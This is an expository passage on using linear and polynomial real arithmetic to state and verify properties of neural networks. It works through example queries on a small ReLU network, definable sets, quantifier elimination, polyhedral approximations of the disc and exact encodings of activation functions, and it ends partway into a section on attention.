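# Linear and Polynomial Real Arithmetic for Stating and Verifying Properties of Neural Networks

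## What a verification query is and where arithmetic enters it

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. A common method is to write the network and the condition as logical constraints over real numbers and give them to a solver, a program that searches for an input at which the condition fails. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, credits the first encoding of this kind to Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. Ehlers (2017) notes in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that their networks had 6 nodes.

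Nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a picture of a cat, so verifiers check narrower conditions. For example, a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by at most 0.1. Another example is a network that steers an aircraft away from others by choosing the action with the lowest score. It should score "do nothing" below 1500 when the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and its own aircraft is fast. Both conditions compare variables with constants or with each other, without multiplying variables together. Some conditions do require such products, such as those involving the kinetic energy of a pendulum, which contains the square of its angular velocity. Linear constraints allow variables to be added and multiplied by constants, and polynomial constraints also allow products of variables. The choice between them determines which conditions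 can be stated exactly and has a large effect on how long the search for a violation may take.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming values by constants (the weights), sums the results and adds a further constant (the bias). It then applies an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the standard choice in verification work:

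ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

A ReLU is active when its input z is positive, in which case it outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Without activation functions, any number of stacked layers would be equivalent to a single affine map.

The worked example has two inputs, four ReLUs and one output:

- h1 = max(x1, 0) and h2 = max(−x1, 0)
- h3 = max(x2, 0) and h4 = max(−x2, 0)
- y = h1 + h2 + h3 + h4

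At most one of h1 and h2 is nonzero, and their sum is |x1|. The same holds for h3, h4 and |x2|, so the network computes N(x1, x2) = |x1| + |x2|. Trained networks can rarely be described this simply. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks of identical shape. The first computes the maximum of its two inputs, while the second, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, computes a function with no obvious description. For a network like the second, one has to reason from the constraints.

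### The query

A typical property has the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))" (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025), where f is the network, P describes the allowed inputs and Q is the requirement on the output. The property fails exactly when some x satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. Solvers search for such an x, so a query joins three sets of constraints with "and": the network encoding, the allowed inputs and the negated requirement.

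Suppose N must never exceed 2 on the box [−1, 1]². The query for this property, Query A, is:

- network encoding: the five equations above for h1, h2, h3, h4 and y
- allowed inputs: −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- negated requirement: y > 2

The solver looks for values of the seven variables that satisfy all of these conditions at once. If such values exist, the query is satisfiable, the values form a witness, and their input part is a counterexample to the property. If none exist, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds on the whole box. Query A is unsatisfiable, since |x1| and |x2| are each at most 1. The engineer therefore wants the answer "unsatisfiable", which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes clear by naming the query's output condition "unsafe".

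Negating a requirement can turn an "and" into an "or". If a classifier must give class 1 the highest of three scores, the requirement is y1 > y2 and y1 > y3, and its negation is y2 ≥ y1 or y3 ≥ y1. Definitions in the literature differ in which constraints they allow. Ehlers allows only conjunctions of linear constraints and encodes any "or" in the network, as an extra output neuron that is nonnegative exactly when the combined condition holds. Bollig's reachability queries constrain inputs and outputs separately. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) also allows a single constraint to involve both. Controllers need such constraints because, for example, a car's safe acceleration depends on its current distance and speed.

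In practice, the three parts are split between two files. VNN-LIB, the query language that many verifiers read and the field's annual competition uses, keeps the network in a separate model file, usually in ONNX format. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) defend this separation in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, arguing that it lets the verifier work on the same model that is deployed. The query file declares the inputs and outputs and lists assertions about them. These assertions contain no quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") because the search for a witness already puts every variable under an implicit "there exists".

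### Soundness, completeness and SMT solvers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always settles the query with a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that uses an approximate encoding can be sound without being complete. Albarghouthi gives the example of the sigmoid, the S-shaped activation 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which no linear formula captures exactly. His linear encoding replaces the curve with steps, allowing any output between 0.5 and 0.73 when z is between 0 and 1. Every true input-output pair satisfies these constraints, but so do many false ones. If the resulting query is unsatisfiable, the property holds. However, a witness may describe a computation that the network never performs, which leaves the query unsettled. A relaxation is an easier set of constraints, like this one, that every solution of the original constraints also satisfies.

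For exact encodings the general-purpose tool is an SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories). It splits the work between logic and arithmetic:

1. The solver replaces each distinct inequality with a variable that is either true or false.
2. A Boolean search looks for a choice of truth values that makes the logical skeleton of the formula true.
3. An arithmetic procedure checks whether real numbers exist that agree with this choice. If they do, they are the witness.
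4. If they do not, the solver adds a clause that excludes the failed combination and returns to step 2. When no choices remain, the query is unsatisfiable.

The formula "x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10" shows why step 3 is necessary. Its skeleton, "p and q", is satisfiable, and only arithmetic shows that the formula itself is not. With N, the Boolean search may make h1 and h2 both active, which requires x1 > 0 and −x1 > 0. The arithmetic procedure rejects this pair, and the search never tries it again. A choice of active or inactive for every ReLU is an activation pattern. N has 2⁴ = 16 patterns, including those that arithmetic rules out, and the network is affine on each one. For larger networks, the number of patterns is the main obstacle, and Ehlers gives it as the reason for building specialised verifiers.

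### The two grammars

A grammar defines which formulas can be written. Bollig gives a grammar for linear real arithmetic (LRA) and a second one that includes products and exponentials. Removing the exponentials from the second gives the grammar of polynomial real arithmetic, called nonlinear real arithmetic (NRA) in solvers. In the table, a and b stand for rational constants, x for a variable, t for any term and φ for any formula.

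| | Linear (LRA) | Polynomial (NRA) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | b, a · x, t + t | b, x, t + t, t · t |
| Formulas | t ≤ t, not φ, φ or φ, there exists x such that φ | the same |
| Example | 3 · x1 − 2 · x2 ≤ 5 | x1 · x1 + x2 · x2 ≤ 1 |

All other notation is shorthand. An equation is two inequalities, "and" can be written with "or" and "not", and the bound |x| ≤ 5 becomes x ≤ 5 and −x ≤ 5. The ReLU can also be expressed in the left column, as a choice between two linear cases. The columns differ only in the term t · t. Satisfiability is already NP-complete for quantifier-free linear formulas, and the known algorithms for polynomial ones are much slower in the worst case.

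Linear real arithmetic (LRA) can describe the multiplications in a trained network because verification starts after training, when the weights are known numbers. A neuron that computes 0.33 · x1 + 0.2 · x2 multiplies each input by a known number, so both products have the form a · x. The same is true in later layers, which multiply known weights by the variables that name the previous layer's outputs. If the weights are unknown, as when one asks whether any choice of weights fits a set of data or whether a property survives every small change to the weights, then w · x1 is a product of two variables, and the affine layer alone takes the query out of LRA.

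The version 2.0 grammar of the VNN-LIB file format, by Roy and colleagues, allows the product of any two arithmetic expressions, although *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes the language as a subset of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. A polynomial query can therefore be well formed, but few tools can answer it because, according to Teuber and colleagues, off-the-shelf verifiers accept only linear queries.

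### Two places for a product

With the weights fixed, a product of variables can enter a query through the network or through the property. In the network it comes from the activation function. If N had two neurons that square their input in place of its four ReLUs, it would compute x1² + x2², and the encoding would need NRA even for a plain upper bound on y. In the property it comes from the shape of the allowed inputs or from the requirement, whatever the network computes. The two sources are independent of each other:

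| | Linear property | Polynomial property |
|---|---|---|
| **Piecewise-linear network** (ReLU, maximum) | LRA suffices. Can N exceed 2 on the box? (Query A) | Products in the property only. Can N exceed 1.42 on the unit disc? (Query B) |
| **Polynomial network** (squares) | Products in the encoding only. Can x1² + x2² exceed 2 on the box? | Products in both. Can x1² + x2² exceed 1 on the unit disc? |

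Both axes come from Teuber and colleagues, who call a query linear or nonlinear according to its formula and sort networks into nested classes. These classes run from ReLU networks through piecewise-linear and piecewise-polynomial ones to a class wide enough to include the sigmoid, which lies outside this grid. Existing methods handle the top left cell best. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that they give exact solutions when the network and both sets of constraints are piecewise linear, although in practice tools often relax even these queries for speed. In the top right cell, a single product makes the whole query an NRA formula, but almost all of its constraints are still linear because the network encoding is usually by far the largest part.

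### Queries B and C

Two further queries put N in that top right cell. Both replace the box with the unit disc, so the allowed inputs are the points with x1² + x2² ≤ 1. They differ in the negated requirement.

| Query | Allowed inputs | Negated requirement | Satisfiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the box [−1, 1]² | y > 2 | no |
| B | the unit disc | y > 1.42 | no |
| C | the unit disc | y² ≥ 2 | yes |

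The largest value of N on the disc is √2, or about 1.4142. Query B sets a threshold less than 0.006 above this maximum, so a verifier that approximates the disc or the network too coarsely will fail to prove the property. Query C requires exactly the maximum. Its only witnesses are the four points with |x1| = |x2| = √2/2, where y = √2 and y² = 2.

Query C uses a square because √2 is irrational and neither grammar has a constant for it. Since N is never negative, y² ≥ 2 means the same as y ≥ √2, and it can be written as y · y ≥ 2 with only rational constants. The witnesses are irrational too. In LRA, by contrast, a satisfiable formula with rational coefficients always has a rational solution, as Albarghouthi points out. A solver that returns a witness for Query C must therefore represent √2/2 exactly, for example as the positive root of 2z² = 1.

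All three answers assume that the network is a function on the reals, as solvers often do. But networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision, and Roy and colleagues count this mismatch among the field's known soundness problems. Every floating-point number is rational, so no floating-point input is a witness for Query C if one evaluates N, the disc and the square without rounding. The property "y² < 2 on the disc", which is false over the reals, therefore holds for every floating-point input under exact evaluation.

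## Which sets of points each arithmetic can define

A formula with two free variables defines the set of points in the plane where it is true. The input constraints in Query A define a square, and y > 2 defines a half-line of unsafe outputs. The network's graph is also a set of points, one for each input-output pair. The expressive power of an arithmetic is therefore the range of shapes it can define.

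### Semilinear and semialgebraic sets

A single linear inequality defines a half-space, which in the plane is everything on one side of a straight line. The connective "and" intersects such sets, "or" unites them, and "not" takes the complement. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, calls a set semilinear if it is a Boolean combination of half-spaces, meaning that finitely many of these operations produce it. Equivalently, a semilinear set is a finite union of polyhedra, where a polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. These polyhedra can be unbounded, and they can lack part of their boundary because the list may include strict inequalities.

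The graph of N is a union of four polyhedra, one for each quadrant of inputs. Over x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 it is part of the plane y = x1 + x2, over x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 it is part of y = −x1 + x2, and so on. The inputs with N ≤ 1 form a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Listing the polyhedra is rarely practical for larger networks, since there can be one for every activation pattern, but Wurm shows that the length of the formula grows only linearly with the size of the network.

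Semialgebraic sets are defined in the same way, using polynomial inequalities. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) describes them as finite unions of sets on which some polynomials are zero and others are negative. Every semilinear set is semialgebraic. The unit disc, defined by the single inequality x1² + x2² ≤ 1, is semialgebraic but not semilinear.

On the real line, both arithmetics define only finite unions of points and intervals, because a polynomial in one variable changes sign only at its roots, of which it has finitely many. They differ only in the endpoints, which are rational in LRA but can be any algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients) in NRA. For example, the half-line x ≤ √2 can be defined in NRA by "x ≤ 0 or x · x ≤ 2" but cannot be defined in LRA. Allowing √2 as a constant in LRA would make this half-line definable, but not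 the disc. According to *On stable semilinear sets in ordered vector spaces* (2026), the definable sets are precisely the semilinear ones whichever ordered field supplies the coefficients, so their boundaries remain flat.

### Why addition and order do not define multiplication

A formula defines a function if it is true exactly on the function's graph. Finkel and Leroux (2026), in *Extending the Ginsburg-Spanier Theorem to Functions and Mixed Arithmetic*, prove that the functions definable in LRA are exactly the piecewise linear ones. The domain of such a function splits into finitely many definable parts, and on each part the function is affine with rational coefficients. They say that nobody had stated this as an explicit theorem with a direct algebraic proof, though *VC-Density in Pairs of Ordered Vector Space* (2024) already describes the piecewise affine form as well known. For a function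 f of one variable there is a short geometric argument:

1. Suppose an LRA formula defines the graph of f. The graph is then a finite union of polyhedra in the plane.
2. Each polyhedron is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A vertical line meets it at most once, because f has only one value at each x.
3. If a polyhedron contained three points that do not lie on one line, it would contain the triangle between them. Some vertical line would then meet it in a whole segment, which step 2 rules out.
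4. Each polyhedron therefore lies on a straight line, and f is affine on the corresponding part of its domain.

No LRA formula defines y = x². If one did, the real line would split into finitely many parts, and on each part x² would equal ax + b for some constants a and b. At least one part would contain more than two points, but the equation x² = ax + b has at most two solutions. No LRA formula defines multiplication either, because if μ(x, y, z) defined z = x · y, then μ(x, x, z) would define z = x². *Model categories for o-minimal geometry* (2021) states the same fact about the semilinear sets.

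The disc fails the same test. If a linear formula defined the disc, another could define its upper edge by requiring that (x1, x2) lie in the disc and that no point with the same x1 and a larger x2 does. This edge is the graph of √(1 − x1²), which is not affine on any interval. LRA also cannot define the function that rounds x down to an integer, because this function has infinitely many pieces, even though it is constant on each interval [n, n + 1) for integer n.

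One might hope to add something weaker than multiplication to LRA, such as squares alone. But Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, point out that squares already give products, because

(y + z)² − (y − z)² = 4yz.

Reciprocals are enough as well, since for x other than 0 and 1

1 / (1/(x − 1) − 1/x) + x = x².

*Additive reducts of real closed fields and strongly bounded structures* (2022) gives a much more general result. If we add any one semialgebraic set that is not semilinear to linear arithmetic with all real constants as multipliers, we can define a copy of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, on some interval. A language with linear constraints, quantifiers and the unit disc as its only curved shape would therefore contain a form of multiplication.

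### Why quantifiers do not help

Step 1 of the argument above relies on the assumption that every LRA formula, even one with quantifiers ("there exists" or "for all"), defines a finite union of polyhedra. This is not obvious, because a quantifier can range over infinitely many values. The disc, for example, is the intersection of infinitely many half-planes, one for each tangent line. It consists of the points with a · x1 + b · x2 ≤ 1 for all directions (a, b) of length 1. But this formula is outside LRA because it multiplies the variables a and b by the variables x1 and x2.

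Fourier-Motzkin elimination handles the general case by removing quantifiers one at a time. To remove "there exists z" from a list of linear inequalities, we solve each inequality that contains z for z, which gives lower and upper bounds on z. A suitable z exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, or strictly below it if either bound is strict. These comparisons are linear inequalities that do not contain z.

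For example, the projection of the diamond N ≤ 1 onto the x1 axis is the set of x1 for which some x2 satisfies |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1. The diamond's four inequalities give x2 the lower bounds x1 − 1 and −x1 − 1 and the upper bounds 1 − x1 and 1 + x1. A suitable x2 exists exactly when each lower bound is at most each upper bound. Two of these four comparisons are always true, and the other two reduce to x1 ≤ 1 and x1 ≥ −1, so the projection is the interval [−1, 1].

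If the formula contains an "or", one eliminates z from each alternative separately. "For all z, P holds" means "there is no z for which P fails", so one negates P, eliminates z, and negates the result. Finkel and Leroux use this procedure to conclude that a set is definable in LRA exactly when it is a finite union of polyhedra. The inner values h1 to h4 in the encoding of N are also implicitly quantified, and eliminating them leaves the four polyhedra of the graph.

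The corresponding result for NRA is the Tarski-Seidenberg theorem. The shadow of a semialgebraic set on fewer coordinates is again semialgebraic, so every polynomial formula with quantifiers has an equivalent one without them. A familiar case is the question whether a · x² + b · x + c = 0 has a real solution x. The answer depends only on a, b and c, and a quantifier-free formula expresses it:

(a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0) or (a = 0 and b ≠ 0) or (a = 0 and b = 0 and c = 0).

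Removing a quantifier can introduce inequalities into a formula that had only equations. For example, the values of x1 for which some x2 satisfies x1² + x2² = 1 form the interval −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, which is the circle's projection onto the x1-axis. Quantifiers can make a formula much shorter, and removing them usually takes far more computation for a polynomial formula than for a linear one.

### What a witness looks like

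Finkel and Leroux prove that every satisfiable LRA query has a rational witness by choosing one coordinate at a time. The projection of a nonempty polyhedron onto its last coordinate is an interval with rational or infinite endpoints, so it contains a rational number. Fixing the coordinate at that number leaves a nonempty polyhedron with one fewer variable, and the same argument is repeated for the remaining coordinates.

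The witness is also short. At a corner of a polyhedron in n variables, n of the constraints hold as equations, and Cramer's rule gives each coordinate as a quotient of two determinants. If the coefficients are integers of at most b bits, each determinant has at most about n · (b + log2 n) bits. For 1,000 variables and 32-bit coefficients, that is roughly 42,000 bits, or about 5 kilobytes, per determinant. If the polyhedron has no corner, setting some variables to zero creates one. To handle strict inequalities, one adds a variable for the gap between the two sides and maximizes that variable.

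Neither fact carries over to NRA. Query C, for example, has only irrational witnesses. Every satisfiable NRA formula nevertheless has an algebraic witness. As Schaefer and colleagues explain, Tarski's elimination procedure works equally well over the algebraic numbers, so a formula that is satisfiable over the reals is also satisfiable over the algebraic numbers. If the solution set contains a small ball, it also contains rational points. For example, weakening Query C to N > 1.41 on the interior of the disc gives it the rational witness x1 = x2 = 0.706, where N = 1.412 and the squared distance from the origin is about 0.997.

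Even rational witnesses can be extremely long in NRA. Consider the constraints

x1 = 2, x2 = x1², x3 = x2², …, xn = x(n−1)².

Their only solution has xn = 2^(2^(n−1)), which takes 2^(n−1) + 1 bits to write in binary. The eleventh value, 2^1024, already exceeds the largest double-precision floating-point number. The thirty-first takes more than a billion bits, although the query has only 31 short constraints. If the constraints doubled each value instead of squaring it, they would be linear and the thirty-first value would be 2^31. Adding the constraint z · xn = 1 produces tiny numbers too, because it makes z the reciprocal of xn.

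Schaefer and colleagues quote a theorem of Vorob'ev and Grigoriev that limits this growth. The theorem covers systems of k polynomial inequalities f ≥ 0 in n variables, with degree at most d and integer coefficients of at most L bits. Every connected piece of the solution set has a point within distance 2^((L + log k) · d^(cn)) of the origin, where c is a fixed constant. The numbers that repeated squaring produces are therefore close to the worst case in size, apart from the constants in the exponents.

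### What a linear approximation of a round set costs

LRA cannot define the disc, but it can define polygons that contain it. If the disc is the set of allowed inputs, replacing it with such a polygon gives a relaxation of the query. The simplest choice is the regular polygon with k sides that all touch the disc. Its corners lie at distance 1/cos(π/k) from the origin, which is about 1.082 for k = 8. For large k this distance exceeds 1 by approximately π²/(2k²), so doubling the number of sides divides the excess by about four. Reducing the excess to one part in a million requires 2,222 sides.

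That is manageable in the plane, but the number of flat faces, or facets, grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose a polyhedron contains the unit ball in n dimensions and does not reach beyond distance R. Its half-spaces must then exclude every point beyond that distance. A half-space that contains the ball can cut off at most a cap of angular radius θ from the sphere of radius R, where cos θ = 1/R. This cap covers at most (sin θ)^(n−1)/2 of the sphere, so the polyhedron needs at least 2/(sin θ)^(n−1) facets. For the octagon's R of 1.082, this is about 2 · 2.61^(n−1), or more than 11,000 facets in 10 dimensions and more than 10^53 in 128 dimensions. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) also warns, without giving numbers, that using only the original variables quickly requires too many constraints.

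Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found a way around this growth in 2001, using auxiliary variables. They approximated the second-order cone, the set of points where x_N is at least the Euclidean length of the other coordinates. Fixing x_N = 1 turns the cone into the unit ball in N − 1 dimensions. Kocuk (2019), in *Rational Polyhedral Outer-Approximations of the Second-Order Cone*, restates the construction. For the disc it works by folding the plane:

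1. Replace x1 and x2 by their absolute values. The point now lies in a quadrant, a wedge of 90 degrees.
2. Rotate the wedge by half its angle, so that it lies symmetrically about the horizontal axis, and reflect its lower half upwards. The wedge is now half as wide.
3. Repeat step 2 until the wedge is narrow enough.
4. Require that the point lie in the final wedge and that its first coordinate be at most 1.

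Rotations and reflections do not change a point's distance from the origin, so every point of the disc passes the final test. Each step uses fixed angles, so its coefficients are constants. The new variable only has to be at least as large as the absolute value, which two linear inequalities can express. After ν foldings, the points that pass form a regular polygon with 2^(ν+1) sides.

| Sides of the polygon | Distance to its corners | Foldings | Auxiliary variables | Constraints with folding |
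|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.082 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 1.020 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 64 | 1.0012 | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| 4,096 | 1.0000003 | 11 | 24 | 39 |

An octagon is shorter to describe by writing its eight sides directly. For a polygon with 4,096 sides, folding replaces thousands of inequalities with 39 constraints. The auxiliary variables are existentially quantified, and eliminating them with the Fourier-Motzkin method would turn the 39 constraints back into the 4,096 sides. Auxiliary variables don't make any new sets definable, but they can make descriptions exponentially shorter.

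For a ball in more dimensions, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski group the coordinates in pairs and bound the length of each pair with a new variable. They then pair the new variables in the same way, and repeat until one variable remains. Each pairing is a copy of the three-dimensional cone, so the folding applies to it. Kocuk counts 1,397 additional variables and 2,286 constraints for a ball in 128 dimensions with an overshoot below the octagon's 8.2 percent. The construction is as small as possible up to a constant factor.

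Two practical difficulties remain. The first foldings use cos(π/4) = 1/√2 and other irrational coefficients, which LRA does not have. Kocuk replaces the angles with nearby ones whose sine and cosine are both rational, taken from Pythagorean triples such as 20² + 21² = 29². For an accuracy of one part in a million, his version still needs only 11 foldings, with integer coefficients up to 1,339,885. The other difficulty is that small rounding errors can have large effects in solvers that compute with rounded numbers, because the constraint matrices become exponentially ill-conditioned as the number of foldings grows. *On the Exponential Circuit Imbalance of the Ben-Tal Nemirovski Approximation* (2026) proves this ill-conditioning and conjectures that every accurate polyhedral approximation of the disc has it, with or without folding. The optimisation solver SCIP nevertheless included the construction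 up to version 7, according to *An Unconditional Lower Bound for the Active-Set Method in Almost-Linear Programming* (2025).

### Query B with a box and with an octagon

The simplest linear relaxation of Query B replaces the disc with the surrounding box [−1, 1]². The box contains the point (1, 1), where y = 2 exceeds the threshold of 1.42, so the relaxed query is satisfiable. But this point is outside the disc, so it is not a counterexample, and Query B remains unsettled.

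An octagon adds four diagonal sides to the box. They touch the disc at the points with |x1| = |x2| = √2/2 and have the form ±x1 ± x2 ≤ √2. Since √2 is irrational, one rounds it up to 1.415 and writes

x1 + x2 ≤ 1.415, x1 − x2 ≤ 1.415, −x1 + x2 ≤ 1.415, −x1 − x2 ≤ 1.415.

Together these mean |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1.415, so y cannot exceed 1.42. The relaxed query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the property holds on the disc. The bound must be rounded up, because with 1.414 the octagon would cut off small slivers of the disc, and a verifier using that octagon would be unsound.

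The octagon succeeds because its diagonal sides touch the disc where N is largest. If the octagon is turned by 22.5 degrees, it has corners in those directions instead, and N reaches about 1.53 there, so the proof fails. A regular polygon that works at any rotation needs 35 sides. The number of sides alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a relaxation is good enough, and a verifier does better to place the sides where the network's output is close to the threshold.

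Refining the polygon cannot prove the tightest bound, y² ≤ 2 on the disc, even though the bound is true. The largest value of N on a bounded polygon with rational coefficients is rational. If the polygon contains the disc, this value is at least √2, and since √2 is irrational, it must be greater. Some point of the polygon therefore violates the bound, however many sides the polygon has. NRA avoids this problem because the query can define the disc exactly.

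### Functions outside both arithmetics

Polynomial arithmetic does not define every function either. Suppose an NRA formula defined the graph of y = e^x. At each x, some polynomial p in the formula, not identically zero in y, would have to be zero at (x, e^x), because otherwise slightly changing y would leave the formula true. The formula contains only finitely many polynomials, so one of them would be zero at arbitrarily large x. But p(x, e^x) is a sum of powers of e^x multiplied by polynomials in x, and for large x the term with the highest power dominates the others, so the sum cannot be zero. The sigmoid and other activation functions built from the exponential therefore need a larger language or an approximation.

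NRA cannot define the sine on the whole line, because the sine is zero at infinitely many isolated points and an NRA formula in one variable defines only finitely many points and intervals. Wilkie proved that formulas in one variable still define only finite unions of points and intervals when the exponential function is added to NRA, a condition called o-minimality. According to Bollig, nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide all formulas of this larger arithmetic. No algorithm can decide all formulas of NRA with the sine added, because they can define π as the smallest positive zero of the sine and the integers as the numbers n with sin(n · π) = 0, and no algorithm decides all formulas about integers with addition and multiplication.

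## Which activation functions each arithmetic can describe exactly

Once the weights are fixed, the activation functions determine which arithmetic a network encoding needs. LRA can describe piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU. Polynomial arithmetic can also describe functions that need products of variables, such as the square. Neither can describe functions built from the exponential, such as the sigmoid.

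### Piecewise linear activations

Let z be the input of an activation function and y its output. The ReLU is the formula

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

LRA can define any function that is affine on finitely many pieces in the same way, with one case per piece, and it can define no other functions, as the previous section showed. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) gives such case distinctions for four activations besides ReLU. These four appear below, together with the maximum.

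| Activation | Exact linear constraint |
|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU with slope γ | (z ≤ 0 and y = γ · z) or (z > 0 and y = z) |
| Hard tanh with limits a < b | (z < a and y = a) or (a ≤ z ≤ b and y = z) or (z > b and y = b) |
| Hard sigmoid with limits a < b | (z ≤ a and y = 0) or (a < z < b and (b − a) · y = z − a) or (z ≥ b and y = 1) |
| Unit step at a | (z < a and y = 0) or (z ≥ a and y = 1) |
| Maximum of z1, …, zk | y ≥ z1 and … and y ≥ zk and (y = z1 or … or y = zk) |

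Here γ, a and b are known constants, so γ · z is not a product of variables. Max-pooling, which image networks use to keep only the largest value in each small patch, applies the last row to every patch.

A tool that accepts only ReLUs can handle most of the functions in this table. The maximum of two values is ReLU(z1 − z2) + z2, and hard tanh is a + ReLU(z − a) − ReLU(z − b). The exception is the unit step, because it jumps at a and every ReLU network computes a continuous function. LRA can describe the jump because its formulas may contain strict inequalities.

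Antal and colleagues also give an exact method that computes with these case distinctions directly. It passes a set of inputs through the network and splits the set wherever it crosses a boundary between two cases. In the example network N, the ReLU h1 splits the box [−1, 1]² at x1 = 0. The ReLU h2 switches at the same line, so it causes no further split, and h3 then splits each half at x2 = 0. This gives four parts, although N has 16 activation patterns.

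The number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Antal and colleagues tested two properties of each of eight ReLU networks that control a hovering drone. The exact method proved 9 of the 16 properties, found 3 to be false and timed out after 48 hours on the other 4. An approximate method, which replaces each ReLU with a convex relaxation, finished every query in under 90 seconds but proved none.

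### The mixed-integer form

Optimisation solvers usually have no "or". They offer variables restricted to 0 and 1 instead, and a mixed-integer linear program combines such variables with linear constraints. To encode a ReLU this way, one needs numbers l < 0 < u such that z always lies between l and u. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · δ, y ≤ z − l · (1 − δ), δ = 0 or 1.

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y = z. If δ = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and then y ≥ z forces z ≤ 0. In each case the other upper bound has no effect because its constant is large enough. The encoding is called "big-M" after the traditional name for this large constant, M. For h1 in Query A, l = −1 and u = 1 are valid, and the constraints are h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1, h1 ≤ δ and h1 ≤ x1 + 1 − δ.

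The formula with "or" needs no bounds on z, but the big-M form does. If u is too small, the constraints exclude inputs that the network can receive, and the verifier becomes unsound. If the bounds are too wide, the encoding remains exact but becomes harder to solve, because solvers begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, this allows y to reach 0.5 with l = −1 and u = 1, and 50 with l = −100 and u = 100.

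Mixed-integer programs also have no strict inequalities. This doesn't matter for the ReLU because its two cases agree at z = 0. For the unit step, an encoding with only non-strict inequalities allows both 0 and 1 as outputs at z = a. The encoding is sound, but a witness there may be false. Replacing z < a with z ≤ a − 0.001 removes the ambiguity but excludes all inputs between a − 0.001 and a from the query, so a violation in that range would go unnoticed.

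### ReLU as a polynomial constraint

Polynomial arithmetic can describe the ReLU without "or" and without bounds:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y · (y − z) = 0.

The product is zero only if y = 0 or y = z. Since y is at least as large as both 0 and z, it equals the larger of the two. Any condition of the form "p = 0 or q = 0" can likewise be written as p · q = 0. Encoding each ReLU this way turns a whole ReLU network into a list of polynomial equations and inequalities, which polynomial optimisation methods, including the semidefinite relaxations of later work, take as input.

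This form can make short algebraic proofs possible. The absolute value a = |x| has an even simpler description, a ≥ 0 and a² = x², so N can be written as y = a1 + a2 with a1 = |x1| and a2 = |x2|. On the unit disc,

y² = 2(a1² + a2²) − (a1 − a2)² ≤ 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2.

This settles Query B, since y is at most √2, which is below 1.42. It also proves the tight bound y² ≤ 2, which no polygon with rational coefficients can give. The argument covers all four quadrants at once, without determining which ReLUs are active.

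However, such an identity has to be found, and in general the choices remain. In a network with n ReLUs, each of the n products is zero when either of its factors is zero, which gives up to 2ⁿ combinations, as many as the case distinctions give. An SMT solver that receives the formula with "or" can branch on these choices in its Boolean search, while the product leaves them implicit in an equation. The product also requires the solver to have a procedure for polynomial arithmetic, even if everything else in the query is linear.

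The polynomial form can also magnify numerical error. Solvers accept an equation if it holds to within a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶. At z = 0 the polynomial equation becomes y² = 0, so y can be as large as 0.001, a thousand times the tolerance. In the big-M form with δ fixed and bounds near 1, an error of 10⁻⁶ in a constraint changes y by only about 10⁻⁶. For a query with only linear properties and ReLUs, the polynomial form is therefore useful mainly as a starting point for relaxations.

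### Activations and layers that need products

Some activations need products of variables however one writes them. The square y = z · z is one, as the previous section showed. Another is softsign, z/(1 + |z|), an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Multiplying by the denominator gives its exact constraint:

(z ≥ 0 and y · (1 + z) = z) or (z < 0 and y · (1 − z) = z).

The equation y = p/q can be replaced by y · q = p if q is never zero. Where p and q are both zero, any value of y satisfies the new equation, so the solver may return a false witness. Softsign avoids this problem because its denominator is at least 1.

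Gating multiplies two values computed by the network, y = g · v, so that g controls how much of v passes through. If g comes from a hard sigmoid, polynomial arithmetic can describe the gate exactly. The ordinary sigmoid also requires the exponential.

Layer normalisation rescales a vector x1, …, xn so that its entries have mean 0 and variance close to 1. It involves a square root and a division, which become polynomial constraints with two kinds of auxiliary variables, s and t1, …, tn:

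- mean: n · m = x1 + … + xn
- standard deviation: s ≥ 0 and n · s² = (x1 − m)² + … + (xn − m)² + n · ε
- normalised entries: s · ti = xi − m for every i
- output: yi = γi · ti + βi for every i

Here γi and βi are trained constants, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps s above zero. Only the mean and the output are linear. Batch normalisation, by contrast, uses a fixed mean and variance after training, so it is an affine map and LRA suffices, apart from rounding the square root in its coefficients.

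Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. Bollig defines an attention head by three fixed matrices Q, K and V. For the vector x at the current position and the vectors w1, …, wℓ at all positions, it computes:

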